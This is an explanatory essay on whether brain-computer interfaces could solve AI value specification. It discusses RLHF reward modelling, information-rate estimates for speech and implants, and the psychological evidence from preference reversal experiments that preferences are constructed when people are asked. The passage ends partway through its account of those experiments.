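# Would higher-bandwidth access to human minds solve value specification?

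## What it means to specify human values, and the claim that language is the obstacle

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves people needs some account of what they want. Value specification is the work of stating this in a form that the system can act on, or that its developers can train it towards. It is one part of AI alignment, the larger problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and developers can succeed at it while failing at the rest. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values it wants its AI model Claude to have, but concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". That sort of failure happens after value specification, which is the earlier step of writing the values down or putting them into whatever other form the developers use.

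A common explanation for why the earlier step is hard is that people know a great deal about what they want but can put only a little of it into words. On this view, a wider connection to the mind would close most of the gap. One candidate is the brain–computer interface, a device that records brain activity, and sometimes stimulates the brain, and links it to a computer. A rival explanation from psychology is that on many questions people seem to form a preference while answering, partly from what the question draws their attention to, so they had no complete preference to send beforehand. Engineers should build better sensors if the trouble is language, but if the psychologists are right, developers with better sensors would still have to decide which of several possible answers to train on.

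### Written instructions and human ratings

The simplest way to specify values is to write them down as rules. Anthropic notes that rules are predictable and that violations are easy to spot. But rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and a model that follows one rigidly can do harm when the rule no longer serves its purpose. "Never give medical advice" works in most conversations, but it would stop a model from helping someone whose dinner guest is choking. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. Reasons apply to more situations than rules do, but they still leave the hard cases to the model's judgment, since no document can settle every one.

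People can often recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability by having people rate answers, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, and attributes the difficulty partly to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions, then proceed in three steps.

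1. Annotators, the people who judge outputs, compare two of the model's responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each output a single number, its score.
3. Developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Lambert credits RLHF with the success of the original ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several components of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text.

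Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to picks, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If two outputs have scores s1 and s2, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s1 − s2))).

If two outputs score 2 and 1, the chance that an annotator picks the higher-scored one is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference counts, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to it. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scored output and 1.31 if she picked the other.

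As Lambert describes it, this formula assumes that each item has a latent strength and that the preferences we observe are a noisy reflection of it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the model comes from matches between players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should turn comparisons of text into scores, especially when each response is compared with so few others. The assumption is easy to accept for a chess player, because she has some level of skill before she sits down and a lucky win does not change it. It is much less obvious that a reader already has a settled degree of liking for a paragraph she has never seen.

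Ratings also carry very little information. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, a 2026 paper, puts one human comparison at roughly one to two bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At two bits each, ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 bits, about as much as a page of plain text. A comparison also doesn't record the annotator's reasons. An annotator may have preferred a response because it was shorter or kinder, or because it got a date right, and the reward model must represent all of that with one number. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same book, describes this as compressing a many-dimensional landscape into a single scalar.

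### The bandwidth claim

Both methods lose information, so one might suspect that the loss is the whole problem. Figures on human output make this seem more plausible. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the interface company Paradromics, Angle cites work by Zheng and Meister that puts sensory input at gigabits per second, but perception and behaviour below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. The Existential Hope Podcast's *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* (2026), an interview with the interface researcher Thorsten Zander, has the tagline that AIs "could get much better at understanding what we truly value" with access to our brain signals.

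Written out as an argument, the bandwidth claim looks like this:

- **Premise 1.** People have determinate values: on the matters at stake, there is a fact about what they want before anyone asks.
- **Premise 2.** Language, simple ratings included, transmits only part of those values.
- **Premise 3.** A wider channel would transmit the rest.
- **Conclusion.** A wider channel would largely solve value specification.

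Hardly anyone would dispute Premise 2, and Premise 3 is a matter for engineers and neuroscientists. The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which is easy to overlook because the word "transmit" already assumes it. A channel can only carry what is there at the sending end. If someone has no settled view on how far a chatbot should trade candour against comfort when it talks to the bereaved, a wider channel would deliver a more detailed picture of a person without a settled view. Some familiar obstacles to machines learning human values also lie at the sending end. A column in Quanta Magazine mentions that people often behave in ways that contradict their values, and that values change over lifetimes and generations.

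Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives the idea of a narrow channel a mathematical form, and the form makes it possible to see where Premise 1 comes in. Cao treats a person as a channel with two stages, U → H → Y. U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgment she forms from it, and Y is the feedback that comes out. Each stage has a capacity in bits, and no more can get through the whole than through the narrower stage. Suppose, as a simple case, that U is one of N equally likely possibilities and that an action suited to the wrong one counts as a failure. Then any learner, however clever, fails at a rate of at least

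1 − (C + 1) / log₂ N,

where C is the capacity of the narrower stage. With N = 1,024, log₂ N is 10. If forming a judgment lets 4 bits through and expressing it lets 2 through, C is 2 and the learner fails at least 70% of the time. The number of labels appears nowhere in the formula, which is why Cao holds that more labels alone cannot get below the floor.

This partly supports the bandwidth claim. If a thousand-bit channel replaced speech, expression would no longer be the limit. But C would rise only to 4, the capacity of forming a judgment, and the floor would fall only to 50%. Cao regards forming a judgment as the typical bottleneck. Zheng and Meister's figure is consistent with that, since it covers perception and behaviour generally, not just speech. So a better way to express judgments would probably not be enough, and an interface would have to bypass H and read U itself. The theorem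 cannot establish whether U exists, because Cao introduces it in the first definition as "what humans truly want" and takes it as given from then on.

### Two models of an answer

Let A be the answer a person gives when someone asks what she wants. It might be a rating, a pick, a price or a sentence. On the stored view, A is a report:

A = V + noise.

V is a stored preference that exists before the question is asked, and the person only reports it. The noise comes from tiredness, lapses of attention or misread words, and it raises the answer about as often as it lowers it.

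On the constructed view, A is something the person makes:

A = f(M, c).

M is the state of her mind, including her memories, moods, principles and likings. The elicitation procedure, c, is how someone asks her, which includes whether she has to choose, price, rate or rank, and the wording, order and setting. The function f is the process that turns M and c into an answer, which is called a constructed preference. Answers are not arbitrary, because M constrains them. If she loathes olives, f may well return the same verdict on olives under every c. But M does not contain an answer without some c.

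The difference matters in practice to anyone who collects many answers, as two invented cases show. Suppose V is 60 on a 100-point scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The average of n independent answers then typically misses V by about 20/√n, which is 20 points for one answer, 2 for a hundred and 0.2 for ten thousand. Collecting more answers is therefore enough to estimate V accurately. Now suppose there is no V, and the same people average 70 under one wording and 50 under another, with the same noise on top. Collecting more answers to the first wording only brings the average closer to 70. Noise cancels because it differs from answer to answer, but the effect of c is the same in every answer to a given wording. The researcher could mix the wordings, but the average would then depend on the mix they chose, with half and half giving 60 and three to one in favour of the first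 giving 65.

A wider channel would help on either view. If preferences are stored, it would transmit V with less noise. If people construct them, it would transmit more of M, and with enough of M an observer might be able to predict the answer under each procedure c. But the observer would still need a reason to treat one of those answers as the value.

### Procedure invariance

The stored and constructed views make different predictions about what happens when the same question is asked in a different way. Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ordering of options. The psychologist Paul Slovic illustrates it with weighing in *The construction of preference* (1995). To find the heavier of two objects, one can compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same order because the objects have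 weights. Asking a person to choose between two options is like using the pan balance, and asking her to rate or price each one separately is like using the sliding scale.

If people have preferences the way objects have weights, choosing between options and pricing them should produce the same ranking, apart from noise that averages out with repetition. In a preference reversal, a person ranks one option above another under one procedure and below it under an equivalent one. If reversals are systematic, A = V + noise is false as it stands.

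Violations of invariance do not by themselves show that there is no V. A defender of stored preferences can add a term for the procedure's bias, b(c), so that A = V + b(c) + noise. Answers would then violate invariance even though V exists, just as a thermometer can read two degrees high when there is a real temperature. The thermometer's owner can check it against a better instrument, but to correct for b(c), someone has to say which way of asking is unbiased, and the answers alone do not settle that. Passing the invariance test does not prove that a preference was stored either, because a constructed preference may come out the same under every procedure anyone has tried. This second limit matters less to a developer, who can use a ranking that survives changes of procedure whether or not it existed beforehand.

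Slovic's article is the classic statement of the constructed view. It opens with a joke that Tversky and Thaler had used about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research best fitted the third umpire. Slovic writes that people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off some "master list". He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments, not to every preference. For surveys about such options, he repeats advice from an earlier paper he co-wrote, that designers should work less like archaeologists and more like architects, building "a defensible expression of value".

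Standard RLHF practice rests on the stored view, or something close to it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in this practice: that each annotator has a preference about a response, that the task captures this preference, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well for many tasks, particularly where one response is clearly better, and less well for ambiguous or value-laden ones. They also think even a constructed preference can be worth training on. If an annotator picks the same response in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a score difference of about 1.1. But an annotator with no opinion can also produce a three-to-one split by following the order of presentation or the surface wording. Survey researchers call such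 answers non-attitudes, and the formula gives them the same score difference.

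## The proposal to read values through brain–computer interfaces

The best-known advocate of higher-bandwidth links between brains and computers is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes implants that record brain activity. In 2016 he told Y Combinator, a startup investor, that people already have a link to their phones and computers, but that it "just has a bandwidth issue". He argued that if everyone who wanted a better link could have one, "we solve the control problem as well", meaning the problem of keeping control of AI systems more capable than people.

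Elon Musk gave a fuller version of the proposal in 2024, in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*. A speaker compresses a concept into a few syllables and hopes the listener recovers something close to it, a process Musk called "very lossy". In his view, this slow output weakens the link between people and computers, and so hinders the alignment of AI with "collective human will". He compared a person facing a fast machine to a plant whose owner wants to make it happy, "but it's not saying a lot". He thought implants might raise human output a thousandfold or even a millionfold. He was more cautious than in 2016, saying only that the idea may help with AI safety and is not a panacea.

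In the same interview, Musk mentions the counterargument that people who can say only a few things have to work out which of them matter most. He doesn't give it much weight, and expects faster communication to be wordier but still worth having. But the argument is a problem for the bandwidth claim. If people settle part of what they want while putting it briefly, a device that picks up the thought earlier would capture something less settled than what they would have said.

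Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also favours merging with AI, but his reasons have little to do with bandwidth. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. They could do this through electrodes, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot", which needs only ordinary language. His more recent interest seems to be mostly in convenience. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as wanting to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a "read-only" device, though he would not have anything sewn to his brain. He and OpenAI back Merge Labs, an interface company that launched with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*.

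### Long's three uses for brain data

Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, makes a more modest proposal, and the one most directly relevant to value specification. He asks whether data from devices that only read from the brain could improve existing alignment techniques. He sets merging aside, partly because its advocates have not made clear what it would involve. He credits most of the ideas to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

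One use of brain readings is to extend imitation training. Developers already train models to imitate what people write, and they could train a model to predict some of the writer's brain readings as well as her sentences. Or they could give the model the readings as an input and have it predict only the sentences. Long hopes that a model trained this way would think about the sentences more as a person does. A model trained on text alone might produce the same sentences using concepts no human has.

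Brain data could also add detail to the human approval used to train AI systems. In some proposed schemes, a person judges an AI system's answers or a debate between two systems, and her verdict is the training signal. A recording of her brain's reactions would contain more information than a yes or no. Long is unsure how much this would improve on asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10.

Long writes that the use people usually bring up in conversation is value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence about them. Many sets of values fit the same behaviour. A diner who orders fish instead of steak may prefer the taste, want to save money, or feel guilty about cattle. Brain readings might rule out some of these explanations, and Long points out that this could help even if nobody ever finds a place in the brain that stores values. He adds that it is hard to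 be more specific without a better neuroscience of value.

In a comment on the post, the neuroscientist Steven Byrnes made what may be the best argument for the proposal. A person reading an answer may find it somewhat funny, slightly gross and rather cringeworthy all at once, but hardly anyone can introspect on fifteen such reactions simultaneously. If a device could read fifteen independent reactions at ten levels each, it would yield up to 15 × log₂ 10, or about 50 bits, per answer, whereas a choice between two answers yields at most one bit. Byrnes warned that the relevant brain areas are deep and may be hard to record from, and he had no opinion on whether measuring the extra reactions would help alignment.

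A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so someone would still have to decide how much amusement makes up for how much disgust. Byrnes's device would measure these reactions, but the weights given to them also express values, and developers would have to get those weights from another source.

Sixteen researchers and specialists took up the subject at a two-hour workshop, described in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. They sorted their ideas into six clusters:

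- using interfaces to extract human knowledge, including values
- enhancing people, so that they can solve alignment faster
- studying how people form values, so that AI systems can form theirs similarly
- "cyborgism", which combines human and AI thinking
- emulating whole brains on computers
- using brain signals as a reward for training AI systems

The extraction and reward proposals depend most on the bandwidth claim. The plan to study how values form does not need it, and would make as much sense if people construct their preferences. In the reward cluster, participants imagined measuring well-being across humanity with cheap devices, or letting an AI system test people's reactions to actions it was considering. A group at a follow-up workshop, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, proposed training a model on brain data and using it in place of human evaluation,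 so that developers would not need to record brain data from every annotator.

When the January participants ranked the clusters, they rated the approaches they expected to help alignment most as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Small groups made these judgments quickly, and nobody joined the group assigned to costs, so the organisers ranked costs themselves.

### How much thirty minutes can carry

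Hubinger suggested quantifying the proposal by estimating how much meaningful data a person produces when answering questions for 30 minutes while wearing an interface, compared with someone who is just typing.

With ordinary feedback, an annotator who compares two responses every 30 seconds makes 60 choices in half an hour. Each choice carries at most one bit, so she supplies at most 60 bits.

She could supply much more without any implant. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. A fast typist copying a manuscript makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The estimate leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, since that makes no difference to the text. Other activities give similar figures. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded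 memorised one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions in 5.5 seconds. That is about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, half an hour of behaviour carries 18,000 bits.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate for an implant. A neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second at about 2 bits per spike, so it transmits around 10 bits per second. The Neuralink device that Long describes, shown in a monkey in 2021, had 1,024 electrodes, and a commenter on the workshop report thinks one neuron per electrode is about the right average. The device would then pick up about 10,000 bits per second if the neurons carry independent information. The raw recording is much larger because it includes the voltage between spikes. If the device measures each electrode 20,000 times a second and stores each measurement in 10 bits, it produces about 205 million bits per second.

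| What is recorded | Rate | Total in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks between two responses | 1 every 30 seconds | at most 60 bits |
| Deliberate behaviour | about 10 bits per second | about 18,000 bits |
| Spikes from 1,024 neurons | about 10,000 bits per second | about 18 million bits |
| Raw voltage from 1,024 electrodes (assumed settings) | about 205 million bits per second | about 370 billion bits |

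Going from 60 bits to 18,000 requires only a keyboard or a microphone. Much of the information RLHF loses is therefore lost because of the rating format, and developers could recover some of it by asking annotators to explain their ratings. A case for implants has to rest on what they could add beyond these explanations.

Zheng and Meister think a brain–computer interface would add little to what people can already express, at least for communication. They call the feeling that our inner life is far richer than anything we can express "the Musk illusion". Because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, she feels as though she could think them all at once, but she actually thinks them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

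The figure of 10 bits per second depends on which differences count as information. The table in the paper that gives this figure lists rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It puts speech at 39, although the same paper puts a narrated presentation at 13. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites almost the same two numbers and attributes the higher one to the sounds of speech and the lower one to the words. None of these estimates narrows the gap to a megabit very much.

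A more serious objection concerns what people do without thinking. Case Western Reserve University (2025) reports in *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a route by which information might enter the brain. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes took in only about two bits about the distribution of angles around them. This doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, because his example is about output.

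*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. They therefore leave room for a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, whose size is an open empirical question. But Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Scientific American interviewed about the work, suspects that neural engineering may never get past the limit.

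The estimate of 10 bits per second is a bigger problem for Musk than for Long. Musk wants people to express themselves faster, but a faster outlet won't help much if they form thoughts at roughly the rate they speak. Long wants to record reactions that people never express. A flicker of disgust at the third sentence of an answer, for example, is not a deliberate act, so the estimate does not include it.

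### Why a high data rate may carry little about values

The bottom rows of the table count everything the electrodes pick up, and most of that has nothing to do with what the person values. Information theory has a standard result for this, the data-processing inequality. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average. Let V be what a person values, B the activity of her whole brain, S the implant's recording and D the output of the decoder, the program that interprets the recording. The recording depends on V only through the brain activity, and the decoder's output depends on V only through the recording:

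V → B → S → D.

The inequality then says that

I(V; D) ≤ I(V; S) ≤ I(V; B) ≤ H(V),

where H(V) is the uncertainty about V before anyone measures anything. No later step can restore information about V that an earlier step has lost, however good the software.

Suppose V is which of two responses she prefers. H(V) is then at most one bit, so the 370 billion bits of voltage contain at most one bit about V. The rest concerns what she is looking at, how she is sitting, her next movement and the noise in the electronics. The extra volume can still help, because a decoder may need a lot of noisy data to recover one faint signal reliably. Jiang makes this point in favour of larger implants, but also notes that a very large recording may yield little that is relevant to a task.

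The same inequality partly supports the bandwidth claim. A person's words, L, also come from her brain activity, so V → B → L and I(V; L) ≤ I(V; B). A complete record of her brain activity would therefore contain at least as much information about her values as anything she says. But this does not apply to an actual implant, because her words do not come from its recording. Recordings from a thousand electrodes in an area that controls the hand could easily contain less information about her values than one honest sentence, so the electrodes' location may matter more than their number.

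The chain also starts from V, so it assumes, like Premise 1 of the bandwidth claim, that she already has a settled preference.

### Teaching a decoder what a signal means

A brain recording consists of voltages or changes in blood flow, with no labels such as "approval". Researchers have to teach the decoder what each pattern means, which Long calls grounding the signals in actual sentiments. They usually record many examples whose meaning they already know, then train the decoder to predict that meaning.

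This works well for speech because researchers can ask a participant to attempt a sentence they have chosen, so they know the right answer. For approval, they usually have only the participant's own report, and a decoder trained on reports learns to predict reports. In one version of the stored view, an answer is A = V + b(c) + noise, where b(c) is the bias introduced by the way of asking. If a participant's true approval is 60 and a leading question adds 10 points, a decoder trained on enough of her replies to such questions will average out the noise and predict 70. Its output will include the bias, but may look more objective than her replies because it comes from a brain.

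A commenter on Long's post suggested relying less on reports by also calibrating on stimuli, such as things people reliably find disgusting or funny. Another commenter replied that different reactions should in principle involve different structures deep in the brain, but was unsure how this would work in practice. Stimuli may work for disgust, but it is harder to think of one that reliably produces considered approval of how a chatbot balances candour against comfort.

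Participants in the workshop had the bolder idea of letting an algorithm find "value spaces" in a huge collection of unlabelled brain data. An algorithm might well find that brain states fall into groups, but somebody would still need a report, a choice or a stimulus to identify which group is approval. Another commenter on Long's post thought that imitation might not need grounding at all, since a model could learn to reproduce the raw signals. That seems right, but such a model would reproduce a person's lapses along with her values, without distinguishing between them.

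One could also ask the person to check the output. Jiang argues that a decoded state becomes communication only when the user selects, recognises and authorises it. A word may be active in the language system as one of several candidates, and a classifier may detect a preference before it becomes a position the user would express. A user can easily confirm a decoded word because she can see it and knows whether she meant it. To confirm a decoded value, she would have to answer a question like "Is this what you want?", which is another elicitation procedure with its own wording and setting. She would also answer it at ordinary human speed.

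### What interfaces can do in 2026

So far, brain–computer interfaces have mostly succeeded in restoring speech and movement to people who have lost them. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters per minute, which they convert to 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words per minute. The same conversion gives about 5 bits per second for speech, half the rate they give for a typist. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on medical interfaces, describes a system that turns attempted speech into text, a synthetic voice resembling the patient's own, and a moving face on a screen.

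Researchers have also begun to decode words that people only imagine. In a Stanford study described in the essay, the implant starts decoding inner speech only after the participant silently thinks the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang". Researchers have reconstructed the gist of continuous language without surgery by using functional MRI, which measures blood flow. That decoder needed long training on each person, worked poorly on anyone else and failed when participants deliberately thought about other things.

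Simpler non-surgical devices are slow. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the interface and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

Musk said in the 2024 interview that Neuralink's first patient had reached one bit per second with only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working, and that the company might reach a megabit per second in five years. That would take about 20 doublings, or one every three months. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has grown far more slowly. A commenter on the workshop report cites an estimate of one doubling every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from an optimistic 10,000 neurons to the roughly 100 billion in a human brain would take about 170 years. The comment gives the year as 2104, but its own figures imply about 2195. The same commenter says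 that the Utah array, a common research implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. Methods based on light or ultrasound may avoid this damage, and could make the historical trend a poor guide.

The main shortfall, however, is probably the kind of signal that implants decode rather than their speed. Decoding attempted speech greatly helps paralysed people, but it produces words, which the bandwidth claim holds to be too narrow a channel. Even a perfect speech decoder would only let its users communicate as well as people who can already talk. Reading values would require signals about liking, disgust or doubt, which come partly from the deep brain areas that Byrnes thought hard to reach.

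### What a wider channel could supply

Even a poor decoder of reactions could add detail that annotators leave out. A decoder might guess whether a reader likes or dislikes the sentence she is reading, and be right 70% of the time. If likes and dislikes are equally likely, each guess carries about 0.12 bits. At one guess every two seconds, half an hour gives 900 guesses and about 107 bits, provided the errors are independent. That is more than the 60 picks could carry. The guesses also show where in each response her opinion changed, which a pick does not. An annotator could mark the good and bad sentences by hand, but that would slow her down, and she might not know which ones had affected her opinion.

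A better argument for sensors is that they might detect reactions she never notices, which she can't report at any speed. Researchers can already predict some choices from brain scans, so such signals carry some information. Measuring them may not require an implant. Long mentions facial expressions, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance, and says that the safety researchers he spoke to knew of no work using them, partly because research on language was cheaper and looked more promising. A commenter on the workshop report suggests that a crude signal of fear or disgust from many people's watches might be more trustworthy than AI-generated feedback, and adds that this could be tested with existing technology.

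A second channel could also expose misreports. Suppose a decoder, trained on occasions when an annotator had every reason to answer carefully, indicates strong dislike when she clicks "approve" late on a Friday. She may be tired, polite, or giving the answer she thinks her employer wants, so the developers would have good reason to ask her again. This assumes that the signal means the same thing on a Friday evening as it did in training. The developers would also have to decide whether to believe the signal or the click, and more complete access to her brain would not necessarily settle the question. A squeamish annotator may feel disgust at every line of a frank description of an operation and still sincerely approve of it.

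## Gamblers who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Psychologists have found that when people choose between two bets, many take the one that is more likely to win, but when they price the bets separately, many of the same people put a higher price on the other one. This is the best-known preference reversal and the main evidence against procedure invariance. It is harder to explain away than a conflict between a brain signal and an annotator's click, where the signal may measure something other than approval, because the choice and the prices are both deliberate answers from the same person about the same two bets.

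### The first three experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the effect before they looked for it. In earlier work they had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while their prices depended mostly on the sums of money. It should therefore be possible to design two bets so that a person would pick one and price the other higher. One of their pairs was:

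- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets have almost the same expected value (the average result over many plays), at $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money was at stake. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) later priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. They did not seem indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 on average when they later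 reversed it and 3.06 when they did not.

The second experiment used 49 pairs and asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet. People usually ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic expected fewer reversals, and they found fewer. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Even so, 46 of the 66 students made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. The larger set of bets also showed that choices and prices depended on different features. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the bigger possible loss and 34% of the time when the safer bet did, but which bet had the bigger loss didn't affect how they priced the two. The ratio between the two prizes affected prices but not choices.

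In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money with a roulette wheel. Each made every choice and set every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The selling procedure gave him a reason to be honest. He named the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and a spin of the wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. His price determined whether he sold but not how much he got, so he could not gain by exaggerating. Someone who asks 550 points for a bet he values at 400 will turn down an offer of 500 he would have been glad to take. Six of the 14 still made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five made it sometimes.

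These rates follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report:

| Experiment | Price requested | After choosing the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary stakes | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary stakes | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real stakes | Selling | 56% | 11% |

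### A participant who would not change his answers

The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when they saw how it could cost them money, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of a half-hour interview with one student who held out. He had chosen all three times to take a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and then 550.

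Lichtenstein showed him a "money pump", a series of trades that he had to accept if he meant what he had said.

1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He swaps it for the safer bet, which he says he would rather play.
3. He sells her the safer bet for 401 points, one more than his own price for it.

He now has neither bet and has lost 149 points, and she can start again. He saw the problem at once, laughed, and agreed that his pattern of answers "ain't so good". But he was not willing to change any of his answers. He would look rational if he lowered the price of the long shot to 399 points, but he did not think that was its value. He also would not switch his choice, because the safer bet made him "a sure winner".

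Half an hour of conversation provided far more information than a choice and two prices. It revealed his reasons, but not a ranking that lay behind both answers. He had priced the long shot at about a third of 1,600 because he had about one chance in three of winning, and the safer bet at 400 because it could not pay more. He partly agreed that he was bad at pricing, saying that his reasoning "isn't so good", but he also rejected the corrected price, which is a problem for the explanation that he simply preferred the safer bet and priced the bets badly. Another student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he used two different models for the two tasks and would not change them.

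The nine students who gave way are harder to interpret. They may have noticed a mistake, or they may have yielded to an experimenter whose comments, by the researchers' own account, became "more and more directive". An interview is also an elicitation procedure, and this one pressed people to be consistent.

### A casino, and then the economists

Students playing for a few dollars might not take much care, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game, and people played with their own money. Over ten weeks, 44 players completed 53games lasting one to four hours. Seven players worked as dealers, and others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Most chose chips worth 5 or 10 cents, though one lost $82.75.

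With favourable bets, the players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which players would pay to avoid. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people set a price by starting from the largest sum in a bet and then adjusting too little for everything else. An unfavourable long shot has a large possible loss, so they predicted that people would exaggerate how bad it was when pricing it. Players would then sometimes choose the long shot as the lesser evil but offer more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet. They did so in 85 of 112 cases (76%), against 20% for the opposite reversal. This counts against the idea that players asked high prices just to keep their bets and go on playing, since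 that habit would have reduced reversals among unfavourable bets. The evidence is less clean than for the favourable bets, since the researchers had to drop 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had treated one of the two bets as worth having.

In the casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that a gambler's mental shortcuts can "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that he has such a system. By 1995 Slovic favoured the view that people construct their preferences when asked for them. Reversals are consistent with both views, and only further experiments on their causes narrowed the possible explanations.

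Some of those experiments came from economists, whose theories assume that people rank their options consistently. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott published a study intended, in words Slovic quotes, "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They designed it around thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. For example, the incentives might have been too weak, participants might have been bargaining or needed a way to say they were indifferent, or they might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. To Grether and Plott's surprise, the reversals remained. Other economists raised the payoffs, or put the money on a desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate somewhat. Reversals eventually disappeared in some markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency.

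### Circular preferences or inconsistent procedures

A reversal can come about in two ways. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. If she values each bet at the price she gave it, she must prefer the long shot, even though she chose the safer bet. Either her preferences are circular, which economists call intransitivity, or pricing and choosing do not measure the same thing, which means procedure invariance fails.

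The difference matters for value specification because a circular preference could still be stored, and she could be reporting it accurately each time. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that regret theory allows for this. In that theory, people dislike ending up with much less than the alternative would have paid, so how much they like a bet depends on what they compare it with.

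Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a choice between each bet and a sum of money that fell between the two prices. In the example, the sum might be $5, and the woman would choose between $5 and each bet.

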